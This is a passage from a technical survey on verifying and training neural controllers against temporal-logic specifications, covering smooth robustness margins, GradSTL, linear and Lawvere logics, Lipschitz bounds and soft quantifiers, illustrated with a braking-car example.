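FalsifyAI, which *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) presents as the first method of its kind for neural controllers, deals with such dead ends by keeping a queue of starting points. An inner loop lowers the margin by local search. An outer loop keeps inputs that make the network behave in ways earlier tests did not cover, even if their margins are no lower, and starts new searches from them. Where experiments are costly, the search can run on a learned model instead. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026)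 uses a differential equation learned from data. A counterexample found on such a model still has to be confirmed on the system itself, and a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the system meets its specification.

### Training through a simulator

Training instead changes the network's weights to raise the same margin. The simulator applies x_{t+1} = P(x_t, f(x_t)) repeatedly, so the trajectory's margin is a composition of functions. If P is differentiable, the chain rule carries the gradient back through every step to the weights of f, and the negated margin serves as the loss.

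A network that brakes at a constant 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop the car from 20 m/s, so with a gap of 45 m the margin of "always d ≥ 0" is −5 m. For a braking rate u the margin is 45 − 200/u, and its slope at u = 4 is 12.5. The optimiser can use this slope, which means that braking harder by 1 m/s² gains roughly 12.5 m. At u = 4.5 the margin is positive, at about 0.6 m. This method needs only the formula and a model of the physics, whereas the prediction loss from the previous section needs a recorded action for every state.

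### Smooth margins and their costs

Minimum and maximum pass the whole gradient to one moment of the trajectory. A common replacement for the maximum of m values is the log-sum-exp function,

(1/β) · ln(e^{βz₁} + … + e^{βz_m}),

where a larger β gives a closer approximation. It exceeds the true maximum by up to ln(m)/β, which can turn a violation into apparent success. If the car rolls along at a constant 1.1 m/s, the formula "eventually v ≤ 1" has a margin of −0.1. With 100 time points and β = 10, the smooth margin is −0.1 + 0.46 = 0.36.

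In *SparseMax-dSTL*, Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with "until" formulas for a wheeled robot and for a seven-jointed arm working beside a person. When they required only that the smooth margin be high enough, their optimiser gave the wheeled robot a trajectory that violated the specification.

Subtracting ln(m)/β removes the false successes, but the gradient still spreads over all the time points, so a brief violation in a long task has little influence. In the robot arm's task, the violating moments' share of the gradient fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 s.

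Damera and colleagues replace log-sum-exp with a function that ignores every value beyond a threshold. For a minimum, the weight of value z_i is max(θ − z_i, 0)/γ, where γ sets the amount of smoothing and θ is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. With γ = 0.5, the values −0.3, −0.2 and 1 get the weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The smoothed minimum is never above the true minimum and at most γ/2 below it, however many time points there are. These errors add up when a formula nests several operators, but the total is known before the optimisation starts. In the robot arm's task, the violating time points received the entire gradient at every trajectory length.

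Varnai and Dimarogonas aimed at shadow-lifting instead. Let r be the smallest of the margins r₁, …, r_M, and let s_i = (r_i − r)/r. Their conjunction is

- Σ r·e^{s_i}·e^{νs_i} / Σ e^{νs_i} if r < 0,
- Σ r_i·e^{−νs_i} / Σ e^{−νs_i} if r > 0,
- 0 if r = 0.

Both fractions are weighted averages in which the smallest margin counts most, and they approach the minimum as ν grows. Their sign is always correct. The conjunction is not associative, and it is also not monotone, so improving one term can lower the result. With ν = 3, for example, raising the second term of (−1, −0.5) to 1 lowers the value from −0.93 to −0.998. An optimiser may therefore put off satisfying an easy requirement until the worse one has improved to a similar level.

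Their test gave mixed results. A simulated robot had to keep returning to two regions, and a learning algorithm tried random variations of its controller, with 25 runs per setting. The new conjunction led to a satisfying controller 20–25% sooner than the plain minimum. Without guidance towards the right route, however, the algorithm found a feasible solution in only 60% of runs with the new conjunction, compared with 84% with the minimum. With slight guidance, it succeeded in every run with both. The algorithm used no gradients, so the test provides little evidence about training through a differentiable simulator.

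Log-sum-exp is also shadow-lifting under their definition, because its slope with respect to each of M equal terms is 1/M. *Study of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Metrics for Robotic Tasks Optimization* (2021) nevertheless lists it as lacking the property.

### GradSTL

Programming the margin and its gradient by hand is error-prone, particularly with nested temporal operators. The earlier tool STLCG, from *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), assumes evenly spaced samples. In *GradSTL* (2025), Chevallier, Smola and colleagues removed this restriction and covered all of STL. They defined the smooth margin and its derivative in the proof checker Isabelle, proved the derivative correct and generated the code from these definitions.

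GradSTL shifts each time interval as it steps through the samples. For F_[5,10], the interval starts as [5, 10] and becomes [2.7, 7.7] if the next sample comes 2.3 s later. When the interval contains 0, the current sample counts towards the result. The running time is proportional to the number of samples times the size of the formula.

In the case study, a hospital robot has 50 s to fetch medicine from a cabinet, spend 5 s at the patient's bedside and return to its dock, without breaking a speed limit or hitting furniture. The optimiser started from straight lines that ran through obstacles and, after 500 steps, produced a path that met the specification. It adjusted the path's 50 points directly, so the study doesn't show that a network can learn the task or cope with a different room.

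Chevallier and colleagues prove that the sign of their margin is correct in the limit as the smoothing goes to 0. Training needs positive smoothing, for which GradSTL uses log-sum-exp. A trajectory that violates the specification can then still have a positive margin.

### Tests with neural controllers

Training a controller on margins does not guarantee that it will satisfy the formula either. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* that training may settle on a poor solution, and that a network that satisfies the formula on its training runs may fail from other starting states. They therefore add a last layer that solves a small optimisation problem at every step and allows only actions that meet constraints on how fast the system may approach a violation.

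For "always d ≥ 2", one constraint of this type is a ≤ (d − 2) − 2v. At d = 42 m and v = 20 m/s, it allows coasting, although only full braking would still stop the car in time. A moment later it requires harder braking than the car is capable of, and the layer has no solution. Liu and colleagues train the network to adjust the constraints during the run, and the quantity it maximises includes whether a solution exists. In their simulations this worked better than fixed constraints under tight limits on the controls. However, the method supports only a smaller language, without "or", "until" or nested temporal operators.

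A filter on the network's actions can also help after training. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a network trained under normal conditions was tested with disturbances and a tighter specification. In the hardest scenario, it satisfied the specification in 60% of 20 runs without the filter and 95% with it, although the average margins were similar. An average can hide violations. For example, nine drives that stop 5 m short and one that overshoots by 5 m have the same average margin as ten drives that stop 4 m short.

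The gains from differentiable simulation are clearest for a related logic, linear temporal logic, which has no time limits. *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, 2025) trained controllers on this logic using gradients through the simulator, and achieved up to twice the returns of methods that reward only discrete progress.

### One trajectory, finitely many samples, mixed units

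A margin describes one trajectory. From 45 m, the braking car has a margin of 5 m at 20 m/s, 0.9 m at 21 m/s and −3.4 m at 22 m/s. Fainekos and Pappas show how to extend the result of one simulation to nearby starts. If every trajectory from those starts stays within δ of the simulated one, and δ is smaller than the margin, they all satisfy the formula. Covering every permitted start this way may take a great many simulations, whereas a single proof in differential dynamic logic can cover them all.

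Computers also evaluate margins at sampled times, and an event can fall between samples. Suppose a crossing lies 20 to 24 m before the obstacle and has a speed limit of 5 m/s. The formula is "always (d < 20 or d > 24 or v ≤ 5)". A car that coasts at 20 m/s from 45 m has gaps d of 45, 35, 25 and 15 m at successive readings. None of these is on the crossing, and the margin over the samples is 1. In continuous time the margin is −2, which occurs at the middle of the crossing.

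Fainekos and Pappas give conditions under which samples are enough to show that a continuous signal satisfies a formula. The margin on the samples must exceed the distance the signal can move away from them, and every time interval in the formula must contain enough samples. If the gap can change at 20 m/s and is read every half second, it can differ from the nearest reading by 5 m, so a margin of 1 m is too small. The lower-bound theorem of Damera and colleagues also holds only at the sampled times.

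Finally, a minimum compares margins without accounting for their units. For the braking car, "always d ≥ 2" has a margin of 3 m and "eventually v ≤ 1" has a margin of 1 m/s, so the conjunction's margin is 1 and training would adjust the speed. If speed is measured in km/h, the second margin becomes 3.6, so the conjunction's margin becomes 3 and training would adjust the gap instead, although the verdict is the same. Engineers can first divide each margin by a typical size, such as 10 m and 2 m/s, which means deciding how many metres are worth one metre per second. Varnai and Dimarogonas's conjunction is scale-invariant only when all its terms are scaled by the same factor.

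GradSTL's smooth formula represents "the interval has begun" by the number of seconds since it began, and combines this number with the margins. Without smoothing, a 5 m violation of an "always" formula that occurs 0.4 s into the interval counts as only −0.4. The sign is still right, but the size is no longer a distance, and the tube theorem doesn't apply to it.

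## Linear logic and the logic of distances

Stating a requirement twice doubles its loss in DL2 but leaves an STL margin unchanged. Classical logic treats one copy of a requirement the same as two, because a proof can use an assumption any number of times. In linear logic, which Girard (1987) introduced, a proof uses each assumption exactly once, so the number of copies matters. This suits truth values that add up, such as errors and distances.

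### Assumptions as resources

A sequent Γ ⊢ B means that the conclusion B follows from a list of assumptions Γ. A sequent calculus is a set of rules for deriving new sequents from old ones, starting with sequents of the form A ⊢ A. The cut rule, for instance, combines a proof of Γ ⊢ A with a proof of Δ, A ⊢ B to give a proof of Γ, Δ ⊢ B.

Classical logic also has rules that change only the list of assumptions. Contraction merges two copies of an assumption into one, so Γ, A ⊢ B follows from Γ, A, A ⊢ B. Weakening adds an assumption that the proof doesn't use. Linear logic drops both rules.

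The car shows how contraction can lead to a false conclusion. Let R mean "40 m of free road". At 20 m/s, this is exactly enough road to stop (S) or to coast for 2 s (K), so R ⊢ S and R ⊢ K hold. Coasting for 2 s and then stopping takes 80 m, which is two copies of R. Contraction would merge them into one, and we could then "prove" that a car 40 m from the obstacle can coast for 2 s and still stop. In fact, it would hit the obstacle at 20 m/s.

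### Two kinds of "and"

The rules for "and" can be additive, with both parts sharing the same assumptions, or multiplicative, with each part having its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* explains that the two forms are equivalent in classical logic. That equivalence depends on contraction and weakening, which linear logic restricts, so in linear logic the two forms define different connectives.

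| Connective | Rule for proving it | Rule for using it |
|---|---|---|
| A ⊗ B, multiplicative "and" | from Γ ⊢ A and Δ ⊢ B, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ A ⊗ B | from Γ, A, B ⊢ E, infer Γ, A ⊗ B ⊢ E |
| A & B, additive "and" | from Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B, infer Γ ⊢ A & B | from Γ, A ⊢ E or from Γ, B ⊢ E, infer Γ, A & B ⊢ E |
| A ⊕ B, additive "or" | from Γ ⊢ A or from Γ ⊢ B, infer Γ ⊢ A ⊕ B | from Γ, A ⊢ E and Γ, B ⊢ E, infer Γ, A ⊕ B ⊢ E |
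| A ⊸ B, linear implication | from Γ, A ⊢ B, infer Γ ⊢ A ⊸ B | from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, B ⊢ E, infer Γ, Δ, A ⊸ B ⊢ E |

A car with 40 m of road (R) can use it to stop (S) or to coast (K), but not both. In linear logic, this is S & K, and the controller chooses which one happens. Doing both, written S ⊗ K, requires R twice, or 80 m of road.

Linear logic also has a multiplicative "or", ⅋, whose rules require sequents with several conclusions. A ⊸ B is the same as (not A) ⅋ B. These connectives, together with negation and a few constants, make up multiplicative-additive linear logic (MALL). Full linear logic adds the operator !, read "of course". A proof may copy or drop an assumption !A freely.

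### Implication as the missing part

The rules for ⊸ amount to one condition, called residuation:

A ⊗ X ⊢ B exactly when X ⊢ A ⊸ B.

A ⊸ B is the weakest assumption that gives B when combined with one copy of A. Affeldt and colleagues tested DL2 and the fuzzy logics for this condition.

Suppose a car needs 40 m to stop, but only 15 m of the road ahead is known to be free. Then "15 m of free road ⊸ S" stands for the missing 25 m. More free road would also complete the proof, but 25 m is the least that does.

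### Distances as truth values

In *Metric Spaces, Generalized Logic, and Closed Categories*, Lawvere (1973) took the numbers from 0 to infinity as truth values. In a commentary on the 2002 reprint, he describes them informally as the cost of getting from one point to another. A cost of 0, or "true", means "already achieved", and an infinite cost, or "false", means "unattainably expensive". Lower values are closer to true, as with a loss.

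| Logic | Lawvere's reading |
|---|---|
| a ⊢ b | a ≥ b |
| a ⊗ b | a + b |
| a & b | max(a, b) |
| a ⊕ b | min(a, b) |
| a ⊸ b | max(b − a, 0) |

If S and K each require 40 m of road, S & K requires 40 m and S ⊗ K requires 80 m. Residuation makes the value of the implication a ⊸ b the smallest x for which a + x ≥ b. This is b − a, or 0 if a ≥ b. Weakening is valid, since another assumption can only raise the sum on the left. Contraction fails, because a + a ≥ b doesn't imply a ≥ b.

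This reading turns the laws of an order into the laws of distance. An order is transitive: if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z. Now replace the statement "x ≤ y" by a number d(x, y) and "and" by addition. Transitivity becomes

d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≥ d(x, z),

the triangle inequality. The other law of an order, x ≤ x, becomes d(x, x) = 0. Lawvere requires only these two laws and considers the usual definition of a metric space too narrow, since it also demands, among other things, that distances be the same in both directions. The time the car needs to change speed is a distance in his sense. Going from 20 m/s to 0 takes 4 s of full braking, but going from 0 to 20 m/s takes 10 s of full acceleration.

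Affeldt and colleagues point out that DL2's losses cover the same range of numbers. DL2's "and" is also addition, and its loss for a comparison r ≤ s, max(r − s, 0), is Lawvere's value for s ⊸ r. The two differ on "or", which is multiplication in DL2 and the minimum in Lawvere's reading.

### Proof systems for distances

Lawvere's paper provides the values but no proof system. *Propositional Logics for the Lawvere Quantale* (Bacci, Mardare and colleagues, 2023) supplies one, and the same four researchers have since extended it twice. A quantale is an ordered set of truth values with a multiplicative "and" that has an implication in the sense above. In all these logics, a sequent φ₁, …, φₙ ⊢ ψ holds if the values on the left add up to at least the value on the right.

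An example of theirs, slightly simplified here, shows why it matters how many times a proof uses an assumption. Let φ be A & (A ⊸ B). If φ is completely true, then so is B, because φ gives both A and A ⊸ B, which together give B. But this proof uses φ twice. Suppose A has the value 0.25 and B the value 1. Then A ⊸ B has the value 0.75, and so does φ. So φ ⊢ B fails because 0.75 is less than 1, but φ, φ ⊢ B holds because two copies of φ add up to 1.5.

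The logics differ in the arithmetic their formulas allow. For formulas with rational constants, the table gives the complexity of deciding whether some choice of values satisfies a finite set of sequents, and of deciding whether a sequent follows from such a set.

| Logic | Operations | Can all the sequents hold? | Does one sequent follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine (2023) | all those in the previous table, and multiplication by a fixed number | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
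| Polynomial (2024) | also products of formulas | in PSPACE | in PSPACE |
| Rational (2026) | also quotients of formulas | in PSPACE | in PSPACE |

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The same is true of counterexamples for a co-NP-complete problem. A problem in PSPACE can be solved with a moderate amount of memory, though it may take a very long time.

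All three logics are complete for finite sets of assumptions, which means that every sequent that follows from such a set has a proof. For affine logic, Bacci and colleagues show this by reducing every sequent to linear inequalities. By Farkas' lemma, if a linear inequality follows from a finite list of others, it can be derived by adding suitable multiples of them. For example, multiplying 2p ≥ q by 3 and adding 3q ≥ r gives 6p ≥ r. Bacci and colleagues then turn the sum into a proof.

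Products need a stronger theorem, which Bacci, Mardare and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Lawvere Logic*, took from algebraic geometry. The Krivine–Stengle Positivstellensatz concerns a polynomial f that is at least 0 wherever the polynomials f₁, …, fᵣ are. It guarantees an identity

h₁·f = f²ˢ + h₂,

where s is a whole number, and h₁ and h₂ are combinations of the fᵢ and squares, built by addition and multiplication alone. Such an identity is easy to check and settles the matter. Wherever all the fᵢ are at least 0, so are h₁ and h₂. If f were negative at such a point, the left side would be at most 0 and the right side would be positive.

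Completeness is impossible for infinite sets of assumptions. *Rational Lawvere Logic* (Bacci, Mardare and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with the assumptions P ≤ 1, P ≤ 1/2, P ≤ 1/4 and so on. Together they imply that P is 0. But a proof can use only finitely many of them, and any finite number of them allows P to be positive, so no proof can establish that P is 0.

Most of the worked examples in these papers concern distances between probability distributions. Suppose an obstacle may stand 40, 42 or 50 m ahead. One forecast assigns 40 m a probability of 1, while another assigns 0.7 to 40 m and 0.3 to 50 m. Their total variation distance, the largest difference in probability for any event, is 0.3. Their Kantorovich distance is the smallest total, over all ways of turning one forecast into the other, of the probability moved times the distance it moves. Here it is 0.3 × 10 = 3 m.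 A single formula can express the total variation distance. The Kantorovich distance is a minimum over infinitely many ways of moving probability, so Bacci and colleagues describe it with a finite set of sequents that only one value satisfies. From these they derive the known result that the Kantorovich distance is at least the total variation distance times the smallest distance between two points. In this example the smallest distance is the 2 m between 40 and 42 m, so the lower bound is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 m, which is below the actual 3 m.

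The same operations can describe a neural network, because Lawvere's implication cuts off negative values just as ReLU does. A neuron that computes max(2v − 3d + 1, 0) is the formula 3d ⊸ (2v ⊗ 1). With one variable per neuron and two sequents to fix its value, a whole ReLU network becomes a finite set of sequents in affine logic. Further sequents can confine the inputs to a box. For example, 16 ⊢ v means v ≤ 16, and v ⊢ 14 means v ≥ 14. Negative inputs and outputs can be made nonnegative by adding a constant. Checking a property such as "the car brakes by at least 4 m/s² everywhere in this box" then means checking whether one sequent follows from the others. By completeness, every true property of this kind has a proof, although finding it may take a very long time.

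These logics can't describe a drive as directly, because they have no operators for time and no differential equations. They also lack quantifiers, so they can express "for all inputs" only as "for all values of the variables". Bacci and colleagues name predicate and modal logics, which usually provide quantifiers and temporal operators, as natural next steps.

Entailment also still either holds or fails, as Capucci and colleagues emphasise. Let r be the distance between two outputs of a network. The entailment 0.06 ⊢ r fails whether r can be as large as 0.061 or as large as 5. The formula 0.06 ⊸ r has a value of at most 0.001 in the first case and 4.94 in the second, but proofs do not carry that number, whereas in quantitative linear logic they would.

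### Counting uses to bound sensitivity

The logic of distances leads directly to perturbation robustness. A function f between ordered sets preserves the order if x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y). With distances in place of the order, this becomes

d(x, y) ⊢ d(f(x), f(y)),

so the outputs are never further apart than the inputs. Lawvere identifies these functions as the 1-Lipschitz ones. More generally, a function is k-Lipschitz if k·d(x, y) ≥ d(f(x), f(y)) for all x and y. In logical terms, k copies of the input's distance pay for the output's. An input error of up to ε then changes the output by at most δ = kε, at every point and not only at the training examples.

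A sensitivity type system finds such a k from the text of a program by counting how often the program uses its input. Jason Reed and Benjamin Pierce introduced one in 2010 for differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. For example, x + 3 uses x once and is 1-Lipschitz, while x + x uses x twice and is 2-Lipschitz, so an error of 0.1 in x becomes 0.2. The types record the number of uses with a graded version of Girard's "of course". !A allows any number of copies, while !ₖA allows k copies, where k can be any non-negative number. A function of type !ₖA ⊸ B is k-Lipschitz. In the Lawvere logics, multiplication by a fixed number has the same role as !ₖ.

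When a function has several inputs, the number of copies it needs depends on which "and" joins them, ⊗ or &. Suppose x and y are each off by 0.1. With ⊗, the distance between pairs is the sum of the two differences, so the inputs are 0.2 apart. The sum x + y changes by at most 0.2, so one copy is enough. With &, the distance is the larger of the two differences, so the inputs are only 0.1 apart and x + y needs two copies. Definitions of perturbation robustness often use this second distance.

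We can derive a Lipschitz constant for a network layer by layer. If the distance between two vectors is the largest difference between their corresponding coordinates, a layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron. ReLU never increases a distance, so it doesn't raise this constant. Suppose the first layer has the constant 2 and the second has the constant 3. Let p, q and r be the distances between two inputs, between the corresponding outputs of the first layer, and between the final outputs. Then 2p ⊢ q and 3q ⊢ r. Multiplying the first sequent by 3 gives 6p ⊢ 3q, and cut with 3q ⊢ r gives 6p ⊢ r. The network is therefore 6-Lipschitz, so an input error of up to ε = 0.01 changes the output by at most δ = 0.06.

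The proof is valid for every pair of layers with these constants, but for many of them 6 is far too high. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ that computes

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0), output = 1.5h₁ + 1.5h₂.

Its layers have the constants 2 and 3, whose product is 6. Where h₁ and h₂ are both positive, x₂ cancels out and the output is 3x₁. Where only one of them is positive, the output is 1.5(x₁ + x₂) or 1.5(x₁ − x₂), and where neither is, the output is 0. The true constant is therefore 3. The product is twice as large because it is calculated as if both neurons could change at their fastest rate at once. No single perturbation can make them do so, because h₁ changes fastest when the two inputs rise together, and h₂ when one rises while the other falls.

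This can decide whether a proof succeeds. The earlier car example required that a sensor error of up to ε = 0.1 change the output by at most δ = 0.5. Such an error never changes this small network's output by more than 0.3, but the product gives a bound of 0.6, which is too large to prove the requirement.

In larger networks, the excess multiplies from layer to layer. If every neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, each layer's constant is 10, and the product for five layers is 100,000. To guarantee δ = 0.5, the input error would have to stay below 0.000005. A Lipschitz constant must also cover the steepest slope anywhere, including at inputs the system never receives. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN bounds the network over one box, so it can account for neurons that are inactive throughout that box. This gives tighter bounds but takes much more computation than multiplying a few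 constants.

### Differentiating a proof

Differential linear logic, due to Thomas Ehrhard and Laurent Regnier, adds derivatives of proofs to linear logic. A proof of B from !A can use A any number of times, as an ordinary function can use its argument. A proof of B from a single copy of A resembles a linear function. The derivative of a function at a point is its best linear approximation there, so differentiating a proof of B from !A gives a proof that uses one new copy of A exactly once, alongside the old copies.

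The car's stopping distance, v²/10 = v·v/10, uses v twice. Replacing each use in turn with a small change u and adding the results gives u·v/10 + v·u/10, or 4u at 20 m/s. Each additional metre per second therefore lengthens the stopping distance by about 4 m. The sum has one term for each use of v, and differential linear logic has to allow sums of proofs for the same reason.

This derivative describes how a conclusion responds to a change in an assumption, not how the speed changes over time. Describing change over time requires a differential equation, such as v′ = a, and a logic with rules for such equations, like differential dynamic logic.

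None of the training and monitoring methods described so far is based on differential linear logic. Its closest link to them is quantitative linear logic. Capucci and colleagues expect that one kind of model for the soft versions of their logic, where proofs can also be added, would resemble the models of differential linear logic more than those of MALL.

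## Giving a number to "for all inputs"

An "and" joins a finite list of requirements. But perturbation robustness and safety must hold for every input in a region, and even a small box around one training example contains infinitely many inputs. A differentiable logic therefore also needs a way to assign a value to "for all". It can use the worst violation in the region, the average violation, or a mean between the two.

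### From the average to the worst case

Take the rule a ≤ −4 for speeds from 14 to 16 m/s, and a network that computes a = w·v + c with w = −0.5 and c = 4. Its violation V = max(a + 4, 0) falls evenly from 1 at 14 m/s to 0 at 16 m/s. The worst violation is 1 and the average is 0.5. The p-mean raises every violation to the power p, averages the results over the region and takes the p-th root:

M_p = (∫ V(x)^p dx)^(1/p).

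The region has a total weight of 1, so the integral is an average. At p = 1 the p-mean is the ordinary average. A larger p gives large violations more influence, so p is a hardness parameter here too.

In the example, every violation from 0 to 1 is equally common. The integral is then 1/(p + 1), so M_p = (1/(p + 1))^(1/p). A second network violates the rule by 1 on a millionth of the region and obeys it elsewhere. For this network, M_p = 0.000001^(1/p).

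| Value for "for all" | Violation spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Violation of 1 on a millionth of the region |
|---|---|---|
| Average (p = 1) | 0.5 | 0.000001 |
| p = 10 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| p = 100 | 0.955 | 0.87 |
| Worst case | 1 | 1 |

The p-mean never exceeds the worst violation, but approaches it as p grows. If m is any number below the worst violation, and q is the share of the region where V is above m, then M_p is at least m·q^(1/p), and q^(1/p) tends to 1 for any positive q. For a violation on a millionth of the region to count at half its size, this factor must be 1/2, which requires p to be about 20.

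The gradients differ in the same way. The worst case passes on the gradient from the worst input alone. In the first example that input is 14 m/s, and the gradient with respect to w and c is (14, 1). The average passes on the mean gradient, (15, 1). For the p-mean, the gradient at each input x has the weight

(V(x)/M_p)^(p−1).

At p = 10, an input with a violation of 1 has a weight of about 8.7, and one with a violation of 0.5 about 0.02. The total is (12.3, 0.87), which points in almost the same direction as the gradient at 14.2 m/s. In the second example, the average passes on a millionth of the gradient from the bad patch, while the 10-mean passes on a quarter.

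Unlike the worst case, a mean also depends on how the region is weighted. Speeds above 15 m/s have half the weight if all speeds from 10 to 20 m/s count equally, but 58% if all the corresponding stopping distances count equally.

### Estimates that come out too low

Projected gradient descent approximates the maximum violation by searching the region for it. Every input it visits lies in the region, so the largest violation it finds is at most the true maximum and may be far below it. For example, the search that got stuck at 15 m/s on DL2's flat loss returned 0, although the network violated the rule by 0.1 at 14 m/s. If the largest violation found falls during training, the network may have improved, or the remaining violations may have become harder to find. A network verifier instead computes upper bounds on the true maximum.

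Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate of the average. One can estimate a p-mean by averaging V^p over the samples and taking the p-th root, but for p above 1 this estimate tends to be too low. When violations are rare, it usually fails. In the second example, 10,000 random inputs have a 99% chance of missing the bad patch, in which case the estimate is 0 for every p, although the true 100-mean is 0.87. Raising p gives a rare violation more weight once it has been sampled, but doesn't make sampling it more likely.

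This matters most for adversarial inputs, which an attacker selects because the network fails on them, however small a share of the region they occupy. In high dimensions that share can be minute. Suppose a violation occurs only if every input variable is in the lower half of its range. With the car's two inputs, this is a quarter of the box. With the 784 pixels of a small image, it is about 10^−236 of the box, and p would have to be 784 for the violation to count at half its size. An average is a reasonable measure when inputs vary at random and small violations do little harm, but a poor one when somebody can choose the input or when a single failure means a collision.

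With a Lipschitz constant, a small mean can guarantee that the violation is small everywhere. Suppose the box has sides of 0.2 and the car's network is 3-Lipschitz. If the violation were 0.5 at some point, it would be at least 0.25 everywhere within 0.083 of that point. Even if the point were in a corner, this patch would fill 17% of the box, so the 10-mean would be at least 0.25 × 0.17^(1/10), or about 0.21. An exact 10-mean below 0.2 therefore proves that the violation is less than 0.5 throughout the box, but a mean estimated from samples does not. With 784 inputs, the same argument would need a p of about 4,000 to give the same bound.

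### Two quantifiers in one objective

The training objective described earlier combines two kinds of "for all". It takes the maximum over perturbations around each training example, which is a hard quantifier, and then averages over the examples, which is the softest of the means above. A specification that requires robustness to perturbations at every example treats both quantifiers the same way. In the objective, however, a violation of 1 around a single example out of 10,000 adds only 0.0001 to the average.

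Averaging over the examples estimates how the network will do on new data from the same source. Inside the box, the worst case is useful when nobody knows how sensor errors are distributed, because it doesn't require a distribution.

Two "for all"s in ordinary logic can be swapped without changing the meaning, but swapping an average over examples with a maximum over sensor errors can change the result. Suppose one example has a violation of 1 when the speed reading is too high and 0 when it is too low, and a second example has the reverse. Each example's maximum is 1, so the average of the maxima is 1. If the same sensor error had to apply to both examples, the average violation would be 0.5 for either error, so the maximum of the averages would be 0.5.

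### Which laws survive

*On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning* (Capucci, 2024) proposes means as quantifiers in their own right and examines which laws of logic they obey. Truth values run from 0 (false) to infinity (true). "Not a" is 1/a, and "if a then b" is b/a. The soft "there exists" is the p-mean. The soft "for all" is the same mean with −p in place of p, which gives the smallest truth values the most weight.

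A loss φ corresponds to the truth value e^(−φ). In terms of losses, the soft "for all" is therefore

(1/p) · ln ∫ e^(pφ(x)) dx.

This formula treats rare violations differently from the p-mean of the losses. For a violation of 1 m/s² on a millionth of the region, it gives 0.002 at p = 10, where the p-mean gives 0.25. At p = 100 the two nearly agree, at 0.86 and 0.87. The rare violation substantially affects the formula's result only when p times its size exceeds ln(1,000,000), which is about 13.8. Changing the units only rescales a p-mean, but it can also change how much weight this formula gives to a rare violation. In cm/s² the same violation is 100, and at p = 10 the formula gives 98.6, almost the full worst case.

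The table compares the laws of the ordinary quantifiers with those of the soft ones.

| Ordinary law | Soft quantifiers based on means |
|---|---|
| "Not for all x, φ(x)" equals "for some x, not φ(x)" | holds |
| Two "for all"s can change places | holds if both have the same p |
| "For all x, if ψ then φ(x)" equals "if ψ, then for all x, φ(x)" | holds |
| "For all x, if φ(x) then ψ" equals "if φ(x) for some x, then ψ" | holds |
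| Making φ(x) truer at some x never makes "for all x, φ(x)" less true | holds |
| "For all x, φ(x)" implies φ(c) for each input c | fails for finite p |
| φ entails φ | holds if the region's total weight is at most 1 |
| If φ entails ψ and ψ entails χ, then φ entails χ (cut) | fails for finite p |

For safety, the most important failure is the step from "for all" to a particular input c. A mean lies between the best and worst values, so it can be good even when the value at c is bad. Capucci also considers sums, which extend the soft connectives of quantitative linear logic to longer lists. In terms of losses, a sum is never below its worst term, so a low sum means that every term is low. But this sum is the log-sum-exp function again, which can exceed the worst of N terms by up to ln(N)/p. That bound grows without limit as N increases, so a plain sum doesn't work for the infinitely many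 points in a box.

According to Capucci, a "for all" over a region is at most as true as a "for all" over any part of it. This law holds only if the part keeps its original share of the weight. It fails if we recompute the mean over the part alone. In the second example, the average violation is 0.000001 over the whole region but 1 over the bad patch.

The last two laws in the table concern entailment. Capucci tries defining the degree to which φ entails ψ as the soft value of "for all x, if φ(x) then ψ(x)". If the region has a total weight of 4 and p is 1, then φ entails itself only to degree 1/4, when it should be at least 1. A total weight of 1 fixes this, but cut still fails. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs, and the truth value halves at the first and doubles at the second, both from φ to ψ and from ψ to χ. Each step has degree 1/((2 + 0.5)/2) = 0.8, so cut requires φ to entail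 χ to at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. But from φ to χ the truth value falls to a quarter at the first input and quadruples at the second, which gives only 1/((4 + 0.25)/2) = 0.47. Multiplying the two degrees doesn't account for both steps lowering the truth value at the same input.

A second attempt keeps a separate entailment value at each input for longer. It also fails, because an integral over a neighbourhood doesn't bound the value at a point. Capucci therefore has formulas and values for them, but no proof system. He suspects that the usual framework for proofs is unsuitable, because it assumes that using a statement twice is the same as using it once.

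Even without proofs, the soft quantifiers connect the definition of a maximum with softmax, the function that classifiers use to turn scores into probabilities. An input x* maximises a function f if f(x) ≤ f(x*) for all x. Replacing this "for all" with the soft one, and "≤" with the implication, gives f(x*) divided by the p-mean of f. At p = 1 this is softmax without the usual exponential step, up to a constant factor that depends on how the options are weighted. For scores of 1, 2 and 5, this softmax gives 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. As p goes to infinity, the values become 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and only the maximum reaches 1.

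In that limit the mean becomes the essential supremum, which ignores any set of inputs with zero weight. This makes no difference if the violation is continuous and the box is evenly weighted, because a violation at one point extends to a small patch around it. It can matter where the loss jumps. For example, DL2 adds an extra penalty to a strict comparison only when the two sides are exactly equal, so if they are equal at just one speed, the essential supremum does not include the penalty.

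### Machine-checked proofs and a first-order logic

A first-order logic has quantifiers over individual inputs. According to Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues in *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, Gödel logic is the only one of several known fuzzy logics whose first-order version has sound and complete proof rules. Its "for all" is the hard version, the infimum of the truth values. They are formalising p-means in Rocq and hope these will lead to an alternative that suits training.

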